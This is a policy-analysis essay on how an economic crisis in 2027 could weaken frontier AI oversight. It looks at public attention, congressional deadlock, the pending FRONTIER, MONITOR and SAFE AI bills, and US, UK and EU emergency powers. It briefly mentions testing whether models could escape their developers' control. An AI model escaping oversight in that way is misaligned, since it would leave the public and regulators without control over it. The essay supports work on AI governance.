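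King's College London's *Short-term priorities can 'crowd out' support for climate policies* (2024) describes a larger European experiment that surveyed 21,000 people in 17 countries about a tax on fossil fuels. About 28 percent supported the tax. Support rose to about 40 percent among people who first read about the climate crisis, but was only 30 percent among those who then also read a reminder of COVID-19 or the war in Ukraine.

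The two experiments are compatible because a relief package gives people something, while a fuel tax takes something away. This suggests that voters in a crisis would tolerate government testing of AI, which takes almost nothing from them. A rule that delayed a popular product or held up construction jobs at a data center would be harder to defend.

### When officials are busy elsewhere

Public worry about AI that lasts through a crisis does little for oversight if officials have no time to act on it. Brexit is a good example of how officials lose time, because the British state was neither poor nor in recession. In June 2017 the government canceled the following year's Queen's Speech, which sets out planned laws, to give Parliament two years for Brexit. The National Audit Office counted 22,000 people in government working on leaving the EU at the peak in October 2019, about one civil servant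 in twenty.

Brexit also delayed other business, including reform of care for elderly and disabled people. In March 2017 ministers promised a policy paper on how to pay for this care. They set a deadline of summer 2018, postponed it repeatedly and never published the paper. A reform plan appeared in September 2021, four and a half years after the promise. Brexit explains only part of the delay, because the subject had hurt the Conservatives in the 2017 election and the pandemic took up the last 18 months. But frontier AI oversight could easily be in the same position, since it is also important but awkward for ministers and easy to postpone. A delay of the same length starting in early 2027 would last until the middle of 2031.

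Unemployment itself can pull officials away from checking. In the second half of March 2020, nearly a million people applied for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low or no income. The Department for Work and Pensions moved about 10,000 staff to process the claims and relaxed its checks to pay people quickly. Overpayments through fraud and error rose from 9.4 percent of Universal Credit spending in 2019-20 to 14.5 percent in 2020-21. The decision was defensible, since families needed the money, but it also shows that a hard-pressed agency gives up checking first.

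Most figures on inspections during the pandemic mainly reflect efforts to limit infection, so they are not further evidence of diversion. The US Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, received 15 percent more complaints in 2020 than in a similar period of 2019 but carried out 50 percent fewer inspections. Construction Dive reports that the main reason for the drop was to limit contact between people. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, says the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped most of its inspections of drug factories in March 2020 to protect its staff. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA GMP Inspections and COVID-19* reports 56 percent fewer inspections that fiscal year than in each of the previous two. Since nearly half of the fiscal year had passed before the pause, inspections must have nearly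 stopped after it.

AI testers work at computers and would not have to stay home in a recession, so a 50 percent drop is a poor estimate for CAISI. The FDA's later staffing problems are a better guide. After inspections had resumed, the vacancy rate among its investigators rose from 9 percent in November 2021 to 16 percent in June 2024, which GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) links to fewer inspections. Staff complained about pay, workload and constant travel. An interruption can therefore reduce an agency's capacity long after the emergency ends.

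### Where attention to AI would settle

Climate change did not cause the crash of 2008, so people worried about their jobs had no reason to think about the climate. If AI caused a crisis, the unemployed would think about AI often. The poster by Sisco and colleagues suggests that subjects people connect with a crisis get more attention because of it. When people tweeted more about COVID-19, they also tweeted more about the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic had affected, and less about climate change and terrorism.

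Americans are already worried about AI. In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 percent of US adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, and that only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In one of these, a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

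These figures measure worry, not how many voters would choose a candidate on the issue or call their representative about it. Two-thirds of the Americans in Kahn and Kotchen's surveys thought global warming was happening, while fewer than 2 percent of Californians named the environment as the most important issue. Concern about AI could be as widespread and as low a priority. It could also be less settled than concern about climate change was by 2020, because most people have thought about AI for only a few years.

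The larger problem is that AI covers several subjects. In a job-loss shock, attention, like new funding, would go to benefits and retraining, while in an investment bust it would go to debt and bailouts. Neither crisis would require anyone to ask whether a model can help build a weapon or escape its developers' control, so attention to these dangers could fall even if total attention to AI doubled.

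The competition for attention would be worst among officials because so few of them work on AI. In the United States, the Commerce Secretary, the White House science office, the National Cyber Director and the Super Intelligence Force would all help oversee frontier models. In an investment bust, the president would want many of the same people to work out which data center companies to save. An oil shock would occupy the Treasury but not most of these officials. A crisis in the AI industry could therefore take more time from AI safety than a crisis elsewhere, even with AI constantly in the news.

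| Crisis | Worry about AI | Talk about AI | Official time for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment bust | steady | up, mostly about debt and rescues | sharply down |
| Job-loss shock | up | up, mostly about jobs | down, unless anger at AI spreads |
| Ordinary recession | steady | somewhat down | down |

The entries are judgments based on the evidence above, and the job-loss row is the least certain. Anger about jobs could spread to other fears about AI, as fear of COVID-19 seems to have spread to climate change and terrorism. Voters who distrust AI companies over layoffs might also want inspectors inside them. Legislators could then add testing to a bill on unemployment benefits, and the public might support the combination, since people in Bergquist's experiment preferred relief packages that included climate measures. Someone would have to write the testing clause and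 push for it while the debate was about benefits.

A loss of attention is not always bad for a testing body. Some of CAISI's worst setbacks in 2026 came when the White House removed a new director and the administration stopped the center from publishing. A distracted White House might have left it alone. Before counting lost attention as a harm, an analyst should consider what the officials would otherwise have done.

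### Putting numbers on it

Each kind of attention needs its own measure. The best source on worry is a poll that asks the same question repeatedly, ideally of the same people. Polls that ask for the country's most important problem also help because they show how AI ranks against jobs and prices.

To measure talk, the analyst can count news stories and searches separately for AI and jobs, AI and finance, and AI and dangerous capabilities. Kahn and Kotchen's result suggests that an ordinary recession would have a modest effect, with a five-point rise in unemployment lowering searches on an unrelated threat by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The pandemic cut the share of climate tweets by more than half, which is closer to an upper limit.

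An analyst can estimate the loss of official time by counting hearings, ministerial meetings and the days between a serious test result and a decision about it. The subject of each hearing matters more than the total. Suppose Congress held 40 hearings on AI in the year before a crisis, 10 of them on dangerous capabilities, and 80 the year after, only six of them on dangerous capabilities. The total would have doubled, but the number of hearings on dangerous capabilities would have fallen by 40 percent.

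## Judging whether a divided legislature could still act

The Commerce Department's AI testing center cannot compel a company to do anything, and giving it that power would almost certainly take an act of Congress. An analyst therefore has to judge whether Congress could still pass such a law during a crisis.

Legislating in the United States looks hard even without a crisis. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, which means divided government for the rest of President Trump's term, according to NPR's *Democrats win the Senate, setting up divided government* (2026). With votes still being counted, Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) put them at 220 of 435 House seats and 53 of 100 Senate seats, including two independents. They need seven Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills,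 and two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

Divided government is only part of the obstacle, since unified Republican control did not produce a frontier AI law either. As of September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, alarm about AI led Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal to press for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But senators expected none of the Senate's AI bills to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), and Trump remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

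### What financial crises do to governments

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) provides the longest record of politics after economic crises. It matches the results of 827 national elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014 with 103 financial crises. An event counts as a financial crisis only if a country's banks suffer runs, or defaults and losses so heavy that the state intervenes or banks fail or have to merge. A stock market crash alone does not count.

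They compared recessions that came with a financial crisis to normal recessions and to severe recessions without a financial crisis. In the severe recessions, output per person fell faster than in the average financial-crisis recession. The table shows their estimates for the years since 1950, as approximate percentage changes from the start of the downturn.

| Measure | Recession with a financial crisis | Normal recession | Severe recession, no financial crisis |
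|---|---|---|---|
| Government's vote share, year 2 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Government's vote share, year 3 | −7 | 0 | +9 |
| Far-right vote share, year 5 | +36 | +9 | +29 (very uncertain) |
| Number of parties in parliament, year 5 | +10 | +2 | +13 (very uncertain) |
| Street protests, year 5 | +30 | −2 | +4 |

For a government with half the vote, a 9 percent fall is about four and a half percentage points, enough to turn many majorities into minorities. In the full sample, far-right parties' share of the vote rose from about 6 percent in the five years before a financial crisis to about 10 percent in the five years after. Far-left parties made no comparable gain.

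Normal recessions changed little, and after severe recessions without a financial crisis voters seemed to rally behind the government. In a short summary of their work, *The political aftermath of financial crises*, Funke and colleagues (2015) suggest that voters excuse an oil shock or a war but blame a banking crash on policy failures and favoritism, and that bailouts then make them angrier. They did not test these explanations.

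The pattern has limits. Government majorities have shrunk after financial crises only since 1950, and between the world wars the far right also gained after normal recessions. Severe recessions without a financial crisis are so rare that, by year five, their effect on the far-right vote can't be statistically distinguished from that of a financial crisis.

Most of the effects start to fade after about five years. The far right's gain is no longer statistically significant after year eight, and by year ten nearly everything except the number of parties has returned to normal. Funke and colleagues reasonably call the upheaval temporary. But if a crisis began in 2027, the worst years would last until about 2032, well after AI companies expect to have handed their research over to AI.

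The results also don't apply directly to the United States. Funke and colleagues measure the division of parliaments by the chance that two members picked at random belong to different parties. In a House split almost evenly between two parties, that chance is already about 50 percent, the maximum for a two-party chamber. For presidential systems, they count only the president's party as the government. A crisis that cost Trump's party votes would strengthen the opposition, which already controls Congress, and might end divided government in January 2029.

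### Which of the three crises fits the pattern

An **investment bust** would meet Funke and colleagues' definition only if it reached the banks. The dot-com crash of 2000 led to a recession in the United States but not a systemic banking crisis. The milder bust that Ramzanali describes, in which the damage mostly stays inside the industry, would probably leave government majorities unchanged. In the worse version, much of the loss would fall on pension funds, insurers and private lenders. The definition would not cover that crisis if the banks stayed sound, but voters who watched a bailout of data center lenders would be unlikely to care about the difference.

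A **job-loss shock** has no precedent in the 140 years of data. Funke and colleagues date a recession from a fall in output per person, but output may keep growing during a job-loss shock. The closest guide is their explanation that voters punish governments for crises that seem avoidable. People who lose their jobs to software that companies chose to build and governments chose to allow might well see their loss as avoidable. An analyst should use a wide range, from no effect to one as large as a financial crisis's.

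An ordinary recession would do the least harm to Congress's ability to pass laws, but would give it the least reason to pass one on AI.

### Does a weaker government pass fewer laws?

A government with a smaller majority may still be able to pass laws. *Resolving Debt Overhang* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) compares the five years before each banking, currency, debt or inflation crisis with the five years after it, in 70 countries between 1975 and 2010. Within a country, the government's share of the vote fell by more than 6 percentage points after a banking crisis, from an average of 56 percent, and the opposition's rose by 8 points, from an average of 37 percent.

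They then checked whether reform followed, using an International Monetary Fund database that scores seven kinds of financial policy, such as banking supervision and state ownership of banks. Policy changed more often after crises. The changes were statistically significant in 16 of 28 tests but small, typically under 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, adopting Basel I, the first international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, would move the supervision score by about 0.33.

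The average change could be small partly because a country that loosened its rules cancels out one that tightened them. Mian and colleagues therefore also counted big changes in either direction, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether crises made these more or less likely. Weaker governments tended to reform less, though this is only a correlation. Mian and colleagues call the evidence for deadlock "less clear-cut" than the evidence for weaker governments.

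The American evidence is even thinner. In surveys, voters moved only negligibly towards the political extremes after past US crises. The two parties in Congress were further apart after banking crises, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Predictions of deadlock in Washington based on these studies therefore rely mostly on evidence from other countries.

Mian and colleagues also looked at terrorist attacks that killed at least 50 people. Governments seemed to gain support afterward, but there were so few attacks that the estimates are very uncertain. The result fits the view that an AI accident would help oversight more than a slump would. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, even though different parties controlled the House and the Senate.

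### Budget cuts and unrest

Unrest can also use up a government's capacity to legislate. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, counted riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents a year when government spending was rising, 2.7 when the government cut spending by more than 3 percent of national output, and about four when it cut spending by 5 percent or more. Tax rises had almost no effect.

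A slump can cause both spending cuts and protests, so the comparison could mislead. Ponticelli and Voth therefore looked at whether a country's neighbors had cut spending the year before. Governments tend to copy nearby governments, so a country whose neighbors made cuts is more likely to make them too, whatever the state of its own economy. Ponticelli and Voth left out neighbors that had unrest, because protest can spread across borders.

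With this method, a spending cut of 2.5 percent of output led to 1.7 more incidents a year per 10 million people. The simple comparison gave only 0.16. Ponticelli and Voth think the simple figure is too low because politicians avoid cuts when they expect trouble. But the direction of the effect is better established than its size, because the two estimates differ tenfold and, in the strictest version of the test, the link between neighbors' cuts and a country's own is slightly weaker than statisticians usually want.

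Unrest over austerity tends to come when governments announce it. In France, protests clustered in the weeks after Prime Minister Alain Juppé presented an austerity plan to parliament in November 1995. After about three weeks of transport strikes, he dropped the pension reform at the center of the dispute.

A state has to respond to unrest with police, relief and its leaders' time. During the English riots of August 2011, London's police put 16,000 officers on the streets in one night, up from 6,000 the night before. The prime minister came home from holiday, and Parliament interrupted its summer break. Relief takes longer. Congress created an emergency unemployment program in June 2008 and extended or amended it about ten times before it lapsed at the end of 2013. Each extension needed negotiators, committee staff and floor time.

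Unrest would affect AI oversight mainly by occupying political leaders, who would have to deal with the protests before they could sponsor an AI bill. AI testers would be less affected because they have no role in policing. In Britain, for example, AISI is part of the science department, while the interior ministry oversees the police.

Unrest would probably take years to build. Funke and colleagues estimate that protests are about 1 percent above trend in the first year after a financial crisis begins, 5 percent in the second and 29 percent in the fourth. American budget cuts also took years to arrive after 2008. In a country where bond markets forced early cuts, unrest could follow within months.

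### Laws that crises did produce

Crises have also led to some of the most important regulatory laws in American history. The table lists them alongside several crisis laws that handed out money.

| Law | Trigger | Time from trigger to law | Party control | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction Finance Corporation Act, 1932 | crash of October 1929 | 27 months | divided | rescue loans |
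| Banking Act, 1933 | crash of October 1929 | 44 months | unified | regulation |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | collapse of Enron | 8 months | divided | regulation |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, 2008 | collapse of Lehman Brothers | 18 days | divided | rescue |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | collapse of Lehman Brothers | 22 months | unified | regulation |
| CARES Act, 2020 | national emergency over COVID-19 | 2 weeks | divided | relief |

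The Banking Act of 1933 created federal deposit insurance and separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities. Senator Carter Glass had introduced a bill with a version of this separation in 1932, but it failed to become law while President Herbert Hoover faced a Democratic House. Franklin Roosevelt then took office with large majorities in both chambers, and the 1933 act passed within four months. Only three Republican senators supported the Dodd-Frank Act, which created a consumer protection agency for finance and tightened supervision of the largest banks.

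Unified control helped both laws pass but was not enough by itself. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers for more than a year after the 1929 crash but passed no comparable banking law.

For each of the regulatory laws, there was also a clear culprit, and somebody had already started writing the text. In 1933 a Senate investigation under the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora was exposing the conduct of leading bankers. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a consumer finance agency in 2007, before the crash that made it possible.

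The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the best precedent for action by a divided Congress. Enron, an energy company, had hidden its debts with the help of its auditor, and Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The bill was already moving through Congress when the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. It became law five weeks later, after a 99–0 vote in the Senate. A divided Congress can therefore act on a scandal when the culprit is obvious and a bill is already drafted, at least if the remedy is narrow and the industry's allies do not want to be seen defending it.

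Divided governments have passed rescues faster than other legislation because the harm from delay is visible within days. In an earlier version of *Resolving Debt Overhang*, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi argued that creditors used the political system better than debtors did in 2008 and 2009, and got bailouts. In an investment bust, Congress might act quickly to save the lenders behind data centers while delaying action on AI testing.

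But rescue laws can carry conditions. The 2008 act limited executives' pay at rescued banks and created a special inspector general to track how the money was spent. A similar law for AI companies could require them to admit government testers, or it could weaken oversight. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In a recession, supporters could present such a ban as a way to save jobs.

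These laws are also a biased sample, because they leave out the crises that produced no famous law. For a typical crisis, the frequent but small reforms that Mian and colleagues found are the better forecast. The famous cases show what else a large reform requires. Carrying out such a reform can then take years. Five years after Dodd-Frank passed, more than a third of the rules it required were still unfinished, by the law firm Davis Polk's count.

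### The bills pending in December 2026

Three frontier AI bills were before members of Congress in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined catastrophic risk as a material contribution, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The advocacy group ARI objected that the bill would override state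 laws immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the proposal, which Republican Jay Obernolte originally led. Her version has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though the two are still talking. Its modest requirements make it the most likely of the three to attract the seven Republican senators Democrats would need.

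Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. That could make the bill easier for Republicans to accept, but a president who can already hold up releases informally has little reason to sign a law that also binds him.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The government could limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

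A fiscal squeeze would hurt the SAFE draft most because it needs public employees to check models, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on independent organizations. Placing ten evaluators at each of six companies would take 60 people, about twice as many as the Commerce Department's testing center could afford in 2026. At the Institute for Progress's cost ratios, they would cost about $27 million a year, the full amount the president requested for the center. If Congress passed the bill without funding it, companies would be legally required to admit evaluators whom the government could not afford to hire.

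A job-loss shock could help SAFE more than the other two bills, because only its limits on the growth of AI capabilities might also slow the loss of jobs. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll by their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. In an investment bust, the same limits would look like an attack on a failing industry, and MONITOR's approvals would delay sales that companies needed to survive.

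| Crisis | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment bust | stalls, unless Congress attaches it to a rescue | stalls | stalls |
| Job-loss shock | some help | some help, with a veto likely | most help, with a veto likely |
| Ordinary recession | stalls for lack of time | stalls for lack of time | stalls for lack of time and money |
| Any of these plus a serious AI accident | strong help | strong help | strong help |

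These entries are judgments, and the job-loss row has the least evidence because no such crisis has happened. An analyst could revise them as Republican cosponsors join or leave, since cosponsorship is easier to observe than the mood of Congress.

A scandal might matter as much as an economic slump in getting a divided legislature to act. In the first week of December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings on allegations that its chips had reached China. Such hearings could build support for AI legislation, as the Pecora hearings did for banking reform in the 1930s, or they could occupy the committees with export controls and leave model testing unaddressed.

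Most measures in the SAFE draft would also take effect only 18 months after it became law. If a crisis began in April 2027 and Congress moved at the speed of Dodd-Frank, the bill would pass in early 2029 and most of it would apply from the summer of 2030. At the speed of Sarbanes-Oxley, most of it would apply from the middle of 2029. Both dates fall after AI companies expect to have handed their research over to AI. The exception to the delay is the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model, which would begin almost immediately.

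## Checking which emergency powers reach AI developers

Unless Congress passes a law like the draft SAFE AI Act, a president who wanted closer control of AI developers during a crisis would have to use older laws Congress wrote for wars, sanctions, arms exports and failing banks. The takeover view depends on officials finding one that fits.

For each law, an analyst needs to know what condition triggers its emergency powers, whether economic distress alone would meet that condition, what officials can then order, and what limits them.

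### Declaring an emergency

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation. The act does not define an emergency, so mass unemployment or a market crash could qualify. The declaration gives the president access to standby powers in more than a hundred other statutes, but to use one, the president must name it and meet its conditions. In 2019, for example, President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border and then used a law on military construction to help pay for a wall. Congress wrote none of these powers with AI in mind, and none clearly allows a president to inspect a model or run the company that built it.

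An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. Both chambers voted twice to end the border emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 are too small to override a veto.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the standby power with the most reach over companies. National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026) explains that the president can use it to block or restrict foreign-related transactions after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat. A threat to the American economy counts, but it must come wholly or largely from abroad. A crash that began with American data center debt would not qualify, though a president might try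 to use the act anyway by blaming the crash on cheap Chinese models.

Under IEEPA, a president could stop a foreign fund from buying shares in an AI developer or stop the developer from serving customers in a particular country. The act doesn't cover an American company's sales to an American insurer. It also exempts the exchange of information and informational materials, and a developer would probably claim that exemption for the text its models write.

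Presidents have interpreted "foreign threat" loosely. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. The tariffs reached 145 percent on certain Chinese goods and started at 10 percent for all trading partners, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL 2026). On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Three of the six justices in the majority also thought that Congress must speak clearly to delegate a power of such economic importance. Lawyers for an AI company would make the same argument against an emergency order to stop developing a model.

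The ruling did not affect the power to block transactions, and it came more than a year after the first tariffs. Lower courts had already ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An unlawful order to an AI developer could stay in effect for as long.

### The Defense Production Act

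Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the 1950 law's three remaining parts.

**Title I** lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Defense Department might use Title I to get priority access to computing power. Title I is poorly suited to stopping a company from releasing a dangerous model.

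**Title III** of the Defense Production Act lets the president support production with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for one shortage normally need an act of Congress, but the president can waive this limit during a national emergency, including one declared over the economy. The sums are small beside the AI industry's spending. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for all uses of the act in fiscal year 2027, or 4 percent of what the five biggest data center builders planned to spend in 2026.

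**Title VII**, the part of the act closest to oversight, holds the definitions and some general powers, including one to demand information from companies. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used that power to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a later president could issue a similar one.

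The original act also included the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control credit. Congress let all four expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Of the four, a government would most need the power to requisition property if it wanted to take over an AI company.

Most of the Defense Production Act is in force only until December 11, 2026. Most of it had already lapsed once, on September 30, 2025, and Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that the government then lost its authority to issue priority ratings, which put its orders ahead of others. Congress revived the act that November. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from January 30 to September 30, 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*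 (2026) moved the date to December 11. Trump signed that stopgap law in early September, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports. If Congress misses the next deadline, a president facing a crash in January 2027 would lack most of these powers.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the act to 2031. Under the bill, the president could use Title I only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. An economic emergency could meet that condition, but the president would still need to find that a material is scarce and serves a defense purpose.

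Economic distress alone does not let a president use the Defense Production Act today, but presidents define national defense broadly. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the act a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. In October 2026 the administration offered refineries up to $150 million under the act, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The stated aims included lower fuel prices, though CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that experts were skeptical the plan would work. A president could make a similar case for half-built data centers. The act is therefore easier to use to support AI companies in a slump than to restrain them.

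### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require companies to get a license before sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Commerce can tell a single company that it needs a license through an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends these letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, usually names particular buyers in them, and does not publish them.

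The act's condition is a risk to national security or foreign policy. Economic distress does not meet it, and the act directs officials to consider the effect on the American economy before they impose a control. The act also exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court, so a company has to argue that Commerce exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

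Export controls cannot recall a model that anyone can download. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

### Money in exchange for control

A government can also buy control of a company when economic distress leaves it short of cash. The Federal Reserve can lend to businesses in "unusual and exigent circumstances", but since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 it can lend only to solvent firms, through programs open to many borrowers, and with the Treasury Secretary's approval. It could set up a program for data center lenders, but it could no longer rescue a single failing developer in return for shares.

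The Treasury's 2008 authority to buy troubled assets expired in 2010, so a large rescue of one AI company would probably need a new law, though smaller deals may not. In August 2025, without a new law or a recession, the government converted about $9 billion in grants to the chipmaker Intel, most of them not yet paid, into a stake of about 10 percent. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gave it little control over the company.

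Buying control works only on developers that need money. In a job-loss shock the leading developers would have plenty, and they could refuse.

### Britain and the European Union

Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations, including orders to take property, if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to supplies of money, food or energy. A banking collapse might qualify, but mass unemployment alone would not. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they last at most 30 days, after which ministers must make new ones to keep the powers. Ministers did not use this power even during the pandemic.

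The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the purchase of a company, or set conditions on it, for security reasons. Buyers of AI companies often have to notify ministers first. These powers would matter in a bust, when struggling AI firms look for buyers.

A British government with a majority needs standing powers less because it can get new ones quickly. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, Parliament interrupted its Easter break and passed a law in one day that let ministers direct steelworks. They used it to keep the Scunthorpe blast furnaces burning after the Chinese owner planned to close them.

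Of these powers, Article 122 of the EU's main treaty can be used under the broadest economic conditions. It lets national governments adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by a weighted majority vote, without the European Parliament's consent. In 2022 they used it to cap electricity producers' revenues and tax energy companies' surplus profits, but they have not used it to run companies. Under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict a dangerous model whether or not there is an emergency.

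| Tool | Condition | What officials can order | Main limit | Is economic distress enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (US) | a presidential declaration | nothing directly; activates other laws | each of those laws has its own conditions | yes, to declare |
| IEEPA (US) | an emergency over a largely foreign threat | blocks on foreign-related deals | domestic business, information, tariffs | only if the cause is largely foreign |
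| Defense Production Act (US) | a national defense need | priority for federal orders, funding, reports | most of it expires December 11, 2026 | no, but presidents stretch "defense" |
| Export controls (US) | a security or foreign policy risk | licenses for foreign access | published weights | no |
| Federal Reserve lending (US) | unusual and exigent circumstances | terms for loans | no rescue of a single firm | yes, if credit markets are in trouble |
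| A new rescue law (US) | a vote in Congress | whatever the law allows | needs the president or a veto override | yes |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | almost anything, including taking property | 30 days; Parliament's approval | only if supplies such as money fail |
| National Security and Investment Act (UK) | a purchase that poses a security risk | blocks or conditions on the purchase | needs a deal to review | no |
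| Article 122 (EU) | a difficult economic situation | economic measures | a weighted majority of governments | yes |

### Four earlier tests

Franklin Roosevelt took office on March 4, 1933, after bank runs had led most states to close or restrict their banks. Two days later he closed every bank in the country, using emergency powers from a 1917 law on trade with wartime enemies. The legal basis was weak because the country was at peace, but Congress approved the closure on March 9, hours after it received the bill. The new law also let the Treasury decide which banks could reopen. About 12,000 reopened within days, and more than 2,000 never did.

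The bank holiday is the best precedent for the takeover view. An economic crisis led the state to shut down a whole industry, inspect the firms and license only those it judged sound. But the bankers did not resist, Congress agreed within three days, and the government had employed bank examiners for 70 years, whereas no comparable corps of AI examiners exists.

The closure lasted about a week, but the emergency Roosevelt declared was still in force when a Senate committee investigated in 1973. This was an extreme case of the ratchet effect. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act and IEEPA partly in response.

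On April 8, 1952, hours before a strike would have stopped steel production during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills without statutory authority. The Defense Production Act still included its requisition power, but Truman considered the procedure too slow and relied on the president's general authority. On June 2, after 55 days of state control, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the seizure, noting that Congress had declined to grant such a power in 1947. A threat to steel supplies in wartime did not justify seizing companies without a statute, so unemployment in peacetime probably would not either.

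In August 1970, a Democratic Congress passed the Economic Stabilization Act, which gave President Richard Nixon an authority over wages and prices that he had said he did not want. A year later, with unemployment at about 6 percent and prices rising by more than 4 percent a year, Nixon froze wages, prices and rents across the economy for 90 days. Looser controls followed until the act expired in April 1974, 32 months after the freeze began. The episode shows that a divided government can give the state sweeping powers before a crisis, and suggests that officials tend to use them on the problem behind the crisis, which in 1971 was prices.

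In 2008, the government used new law and money to take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private companies that back American mortgages. At the end of July, Congress created a regulator with the power to take charge of them. The regulator did so 39 days later, on September 7, and the Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion in exchange for preferred shares and rights to 79.9 percent of its common stock. Both companies were still under government control at the start of 2026.

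On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion and took a 79.9 percent stake in the company. The Treasury sold the last of the government's shares in December 2012. Owning most of AIG did not always let officials control its decisions. In March 2009 the company paid $165 million in bonuses that the administration disliked but concluded it could not legally stop. In 2015, more than two years after the government sold its last shares, a judge held that the Federal Reserve had lacked the authority to demand them, though an appeals court later threw out the case on other grounds.

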